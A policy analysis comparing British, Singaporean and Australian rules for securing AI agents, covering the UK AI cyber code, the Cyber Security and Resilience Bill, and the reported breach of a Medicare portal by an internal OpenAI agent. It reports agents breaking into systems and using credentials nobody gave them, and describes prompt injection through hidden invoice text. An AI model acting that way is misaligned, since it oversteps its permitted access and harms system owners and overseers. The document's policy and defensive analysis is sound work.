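The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. The code has thirteen principles and divides responsibility among three main groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy it in their own infrastructure, and data custodians keep the data accurate and control who may use it.

| Mainly responsible | Principles |
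|---|---|
| Developers, operators and data custodians | Train staff about AI threats (1); track and protect assets (5); secure the supply chain (7) |
| Developers and operators | Design for security (2); assess threats and manage risks (3); enable human responsibility (4); secure the infrastructure (6); test (9); supply updates (11); monitor behaviour (12); dispose of data and models properly (13) |
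| Developers | Document data, models and prompts (8) |
| Mostly operators, with information from developers | Communicate with users and others affected (10) |

The company that built the invoice-paying agent and the company that trained its model are both developers. The bookkeeper's employer is the system operator, and also a data custodian for its own mailbox and payment records. The code therefore gives each company a share of the work, which is hard to do under the American purchasing rules.

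Within each principle, "shall" marks a requirement of the code and "should" marks a recommendation. Both are voluntary, but the distinction shows what the government thought essential. The code includes several measures that Congress left out of sections 1512 and 1513 of the 2026 defence act.

| Measure for the invoice agent | The code's wording |
|---|---|
| An identity of its own | None |
| Least privilege | Shall: grant only the permissions the system needs to function |
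| Logs | Shall: record system and user actions. Should: analyse them |
| Human approval | Should: build in the means for human oversight |
| Tests | Shall: test before release and before deployment. Should: use independent testers |
| A way to halt the agent | None |
| Incidents | Shall: keep a tested incident plan. Should: help users contain the damage |
| Protection of the weights | Shall: protect confidential weights in proportion to the risk |

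The code also covers threats that a developer can't remove, which is realistic for prompt injection. The developer has to tell the operator, who has to tell the users. Suppose the developer knew that hidden text in an invoice could still fool the agent one time in five hundred. The bookkeeper, who would otherwise have no reason to check, would be told of this risk and might decide to approve every new payee personally.

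A major update should count as a new version and go through security tests again. That provision suits agents, but it is only a recommendation.

Before publishing the code, the government asked for views between May and August 2024. It received 123 responses, according to the UK government's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*, and 80 per cent supported the plan for a code followed by a global standard. Support for each of the draft's twelve principles ranged from 83 to 90 per cent. These figures mean less because the code is voluntary, so a company can support a principle and then not follow it.

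The code barely distinguishes an agent from a chatbot. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's technical authority on cybersecurity, went further in August 2026, again through guidance. It urged organisations to run autonomous agents in sandboxes (isolated environments), with human oversight and tight access controls, according to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026).

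### A standard without a statute

The UK government planned from the start to take the AI code to ETSI. Hunton's *UK Publishes AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Implementation Guide* lists the planned documents as a standard, TS 104 223, and an accompanying guide, TR 104 128. ETSI published TS 104 223 as a technical specification in April 2025 and announced a full European Standard, EN 304 223, in January 2026.

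| Step | Connected devices | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary code | October 2018 | January 2025 |
| ETSI technical specification | February 2019 | April 2025 |
| European Standard | June 2020 | January 2026 |
| British statute | December 2022 | None |
| Duties in force | April 2024 | None |

The AI code became a European Standard, EN 304 223, in about a year, compared with twenty months for the device code. But no British statute or regulation appears to refer to the AI code or to EN 304 223. A buyer can put the standard into a contract, and a court might one day treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done, but neither possibility obliges a developer to do anything now.

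If the AI code took as long as the device code did to lead to legal duties, those duties would begin in August 2030. That would be very late for rules on AI agents. A statute could come sooner this time, because ETSI has finished the standard and ministers could copy the structure of the device law.

The device law covers little of the problem. A smart speaker with an AI agent inside is a connected consumer product, so its maker must follow the three rules. The act doesn't apply to a company that offers the same agent only through a website, because that company sells no connected device.

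### What the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covers

Ministers introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 12 November 2025 (*Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes*, 2025). It amends 2018 regulations that cover operators of essential services, such as hospitals, power companies and water suppliers, and some digital services, such as cloud computing. Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* lists the main additions as data centres, managed service providers (companies that run other organisations' IT) and "critical suppliers" that a regulator designates.

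A covered organisation would have to send a first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, with copies of both to the NCSC, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Data centres, managed service providers and digital services would then have to identify and notify the customers likely to have been harmed. An incident could qualify even if it had not interrupted a service, so an AI agent that quietly gained access to a hospital's records system might count before it did any visible harm.

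The Bill as introduced applies to organisations that provide certain listed services, and training or selling an AI model isn't one of them. A frontier developer could still be covered if it operates a data centre or provides a cloud service. It would then have to secure the network and systems behind that service, which is different from limiting what its agents do on other people's networks.

The forty-person coding company would probably fall outside the Bill. It might look like a managed service provider if its agent had standing access to customers' systems, but the Bill leaves out small companies unless a regulator designates them as critical suppliers. A regulator might designate the company if several hospitals came to depend on the agent for their patient software. The hospitals would have duties whether or not the company was designated, and could demand better security from it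 before buying.

The UK government says it will use secondary legislation to set out what regulated organisations must do about risks from their suppliers. Possible measures include contract terms, security checks and continuity plans. Secondary legislation consists of regulations that ministers make under an act, usually with Parliament's approval, though members cannot amend them. Travers Smith notes that many of the Bill's main reforms need such regulations before they take effect. Many companies would therefore face a wait between royal assent and the new requirements, similar to the wait American contractors had under CMMC.

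By late November 2026, the two Houses of Parliament were settling their last differences over the Bill. Business Quarter reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December.

### The late addition on AI

The Bill became a vehicle for AI rules only in its final months. Kelly (2026) reported on 7 September, in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, that members of the House of Lords had called for emergency powers, including an AI "kill switch" to shut down dangerous systems. As the headline suggests, such a power has limits for a country that relies on foreign technology. Britain could order a data centre in Wales to stop running a model. If the model ran in Texas, Britain alone could at most block British customers from using it, and a hospital that had come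 to depend on the model would lose access too.

On 12 October the government said it would explore changes to the Bill to deal with AI that evades human oversight. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) also promised work on how to report "near misses" and how the state should respond to an incident involving agents. Such an incident could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.

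Reports of near misses involving AI agents could be particularly useful. Suppose a coding agent finds an old administrator password, tries it on a hospital server and fails because the hospital changed the password last week. No incident has occurred, and the hospital may never notice the attempt. But the developer would learn that its agent uses credentials nobody gave it, which could succeed at another hospital that hasn't changed its password. Aviation regulators have collected near-miss reports for decades. The difficulty is volume, since a developer running millions of agent sessions could produce thousands of failed logins a day, most of them harmless.

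A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says it is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents occur and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation and consultation with industry would follow. The amendment therefore creates a power to make rules, and companies would not know what they must do until the regulations are made.

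The main objection so far is that the power is too broad. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece for UnHerd, argues that the clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, with very broad discretion. This is a fair concern, because Parliament would approve the power before anyone had drafted the regulations and couldn't amend them later. But a clause limited to companies based in Britain would miss nearly all the developers of the most capable models. In practice the power would be strongest over companies with staff or customers in Britain, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all have London offices and so have something to lose by refusing an inspection.

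The government has considered other additions, including a possible ban, proposed in August, on essential services buying from risky vendors (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*). It would resemble the American ban on Huawei equipment but would protect hospitals and utilities directly.

The budget of 28 October went beyond AI, with a Treasury promise to consult in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit", according to Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*. Martin notes that the pledge is one bullet point in a 166-page document, and that the government had not decided whether to let victims sue or to place statutory duties on vendors. The choice would matter a great deal to the forty-person company, which would know in advance what to do under statutory duties. If victims could sue instead, a judge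 would decide after a breach whether the company had done enough, and its insurer might end up setting the standard.

### Singapore's controls for agents

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) published its *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* in October 2024, three months before the British code. The two governments read each other's work, and the UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* lists the Singaporean guidelines among its references. CSA organised its advice by stage of a system's life, from planning to disposal, and published a companion guide of practical measures.

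In October 2025 CSA opened a draft addendum on agents for comment until the end of the year. Under the addendum, the owner starts by drawing each step of an agent's workflow, then marks where untrusted material enters and traces how far it can travel, a method that security engineers call taint tracing. For the invoice agent, an email from a stranger is untrusted. If its text can flow into the step that chooses the bank account, the thief could use that path, so the owner can put a check on it. For example, the owner might let the agent read the amount from the invoice but take the account number only from the company's own records.

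This has an advantage over a general instruction to resist prompt injection, because the owner only needs to know what would happen if the model were fooled, not whether it will be.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and promotes the digital economy, launched the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on 22 January 2026. It is addressed mainly to organisations that deploy agents, and has four parts:

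- **Assess and limit the risk beforehand.** An organisation weighs how much an agent can access, whether it can change data or only read it, and whether its actions are reversible. It then limits the agent's tools and permissions and makes sure somebody can take it offline.
- **Keep people accountable.** A named person answers for the agent, and the organisation decides which actions need approval, such as payments or permanent deletion.
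- **Apply technical controls.** The organisation tests whether the agent follows policy and uses its tools correctly, introduces it gradually and monitors it afterwards.
- **Inform the users.** People who work with the agent learn what it can do, what it may get wrong and whom to contact.

IMDA also recommends that each agent have its own identity, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and that an agent acting for somebody have no more rights than that person. Together, these measures cover identity and halting the agent, the two subjects missing from the British code. To address the problem of tired users approving everything, IMDA advises organisations to train the people who approve actions and to check from time to time whether their oversight works.

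An auditor could test that last item cheaply. If the bookkeeper approves new payees, the company could submit one false payee a month and see whether the bookkeeper catches it.

Both the CSA guidance and the IMDA framework are voluntary. An organisation that gave its agent every permission and kept no logs would break neither, though it would still be responsible for the agent's actions under ordinary law. If the agent leaked customers' details, for example, the organisation could face a penalty under the Personal Data Protection Act for failing to protect them. The regulator could then use the guidance as a list of reasonable steps the organisation had not taken.

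Singapore has no AI statute, but it could also make some rules binding under existing law. Its Cybersecurity Act 2018 lets the commissioner of cybersecurity issue codes of practice and directions to the owners of critical systems in sectors such as energy, banking and health. The commissioner could require agent identity and emergency shutdown in such a code. The code would bind a power company that used agents in its control room, but not the bookkeeper's employer or the model's developer.

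### The Medicare breach

Around 4 a.m. on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament in November.

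OpenAI later explained that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public interface, without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
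|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber officials know by about this date | 92 |

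The public learned of the breach only in the last week of September. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent had accessed both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*). Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he was disappointed. Hollingworth also reported that the incident might have affected three other government systems.

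Most of the delay was OpenAI's, but it had two parts that need different remedies. For 54 days or slightly less, OpenAI apparently had a record of the break-in but had not noticed it. It found the incident in a retrospective review of what Information Age quotes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The voluntary British code would have asked a company in this position to log its agents' actions (a "shall") and, less strongly, to analyse the logs for unexpected behaviour (a "should"). The Medicare case suggests that analysing the logs is at least as important as keeping them. An automatic alarm for agents that send commands to a server where they have no account would have been more useful than complete logs that nobody had read.

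The delay over the next 29 days would be easier to reduce by law. If OpenAI had been required to report to Australia within 72 hours of discovery, its report would have been due no later than 15 August, 26 days before the email arrived.

The government also delayed, though for less time. OpenAI emailed an address where members of the public send tips about security flaws, and the message went unread for almost 36 hours, until a "daily sweep" of the inbox. It did not reach the national officials who handle serious incidents until about 19 September. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its email, so a phone call could have started the investigation on the first day. A reporting law would have to name an office that reads its messages day and night.

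A law modelled on the British Bill would have helped much less than a duty on OpenAI. The Bill's deadlines apply to the organisation that provides the service, and start when that organisation becomes aware of an incident. If those deadlines had applied to Services Australia, and had started when staff found the email at 2.12 p.m. on 11 September, its first notice would have been due the next afternoon and its full report on 14 September. The national officials would have known a week sooner. OpenAI could still have waited 83 days to write the email, unless regulations under the new AI clause imposed a separate duty on developers.

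### What Australia has proposed since

Before the breach, Australia had been moving away from a general AI law. In September 2024 the government published a voluntary AI safety standard and, on the same day, proposed making similar safeguards compulsory for high-risk uses. It dropped that proposal in its National AI Plan of December 2025 and chose to rely on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute.

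Those existing laws did not suit the Medicare case well. Owners of critical infrastructure have to report serious cyber incidents, within 12 hours in the worst cases, but a company whose agent breaks into somebody else's system has no such duty. The privacy law requires an organisation to disclose a breach of the personal information it holds if serious harm is likely, and OpenAI found no sign that its agent had accessed any personal information.

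| Australian measure | Date | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for high-risk AI | Proposed September 2024 | Planned statute, dropped in December 2025 |
| Guidance for AI adoption | October 2025 | Voluntary guidance |
| Taskforce and rapid review by government agencies | After the breach | Internal government work; no duties on companies |
| AI safety legislation | Planned for 2027 | Would be a statute if Parliament passes it |

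None of the measures since the breach is a purchasing rule. Such a rule could have covered the incident only if OpenAI had wanted other government contracts and Australia had made prompt disclosure a condition of bidding.

Australia has a faster tool for its government's own systems. In February 2025 the head of the Home Affairs Department issued a mandatory direction to remove DeepSeek's products from federal government devices, less than a month after the Chinese company's latest model became famous. The US Congress didn't pass a similar ban for the Pentagon until December. A direction could just as easily require government bodies to patch every public data portal within a week. But it binds only government bodies, so it couldn't require a company in San Francisco to monitor its AI agents.

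The strongest case against rushing the 2027 law is that the direct harm was small and a human hacker could also have used the portal's flaw. Services Australia would have had to fix the flaw whoever found it, and a statute aimed only at AI developers would leave the next weak portal open to criminals. But the agency can repair its servers while the law requires developers to report what their agents have done, and it first learned of the flaw from OpenAI's email.

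### What moved each government towards law

Britain had a published standard for household devices, evidence that most makers were ignoring the advice, and a few requirements that were easy to check. Ministers had time to consult, and no single disaster forced the decision.

The AI clause of October 2026 looks more like a response to events. The government acted less than three weeks after Australia disclosed the Medicare breach, and only months after OpenAI's test agents had broken into Hugging Face. The timing doesn't prove that either incident caused the decision, and the Lords had called for emergency powers before the Medicare disclosure. Martin connects the separate promise on software liability to alarm in Westminster about the cost of cyberattacks, including the 2025 hack of the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion.

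The link is much clearer in Australia. Ministers there had dropped their plan for binding rules, but Information Age reports that the breach gave them more reason to introduce AI safety legislation. Singapore had no comparable public shock, and its rules for AI agents remain guidance.

Britain's AI security code came from its technology department, and Singapore's guidance came from its cybersecurity agency and its digital regulator. A breach at a civilian health portal prompted Australia's plans. None of the three governments started with defence purchasing, though Britain and Australia both have ways to impose security requirements through it. Britain's Ministry of Defence has for years put cybersecurity terms into its contracts and required suppliers to pass them down to subcontractors, and Australia's defence department vets its suppliers' security through a membership scheme.

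One reason may be that ministers in a parliamentary system usually command a majority and can pass an ordinary bill, so they have less need to attach their proposals to an annual defence act. Parliamentary time is still scarce, though, and the British government added its AI clause to a cybersecurity bill that was already close to passing, much as an American senator might.

Another reason is probably that the British, Australian and Singaporean armed forces buy far less AI than the Pentagon, so a large American developer could refuse their terms and lose little revenue. Britain used legislation rather than military contracts even with Huawei, where it had a serious national security concern. It passed a telecoms security act in 2021 and used it the next year to order phone companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The order applied to those companies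 because they ran public networks, whether or not they had ever sold anything to the armed forces.
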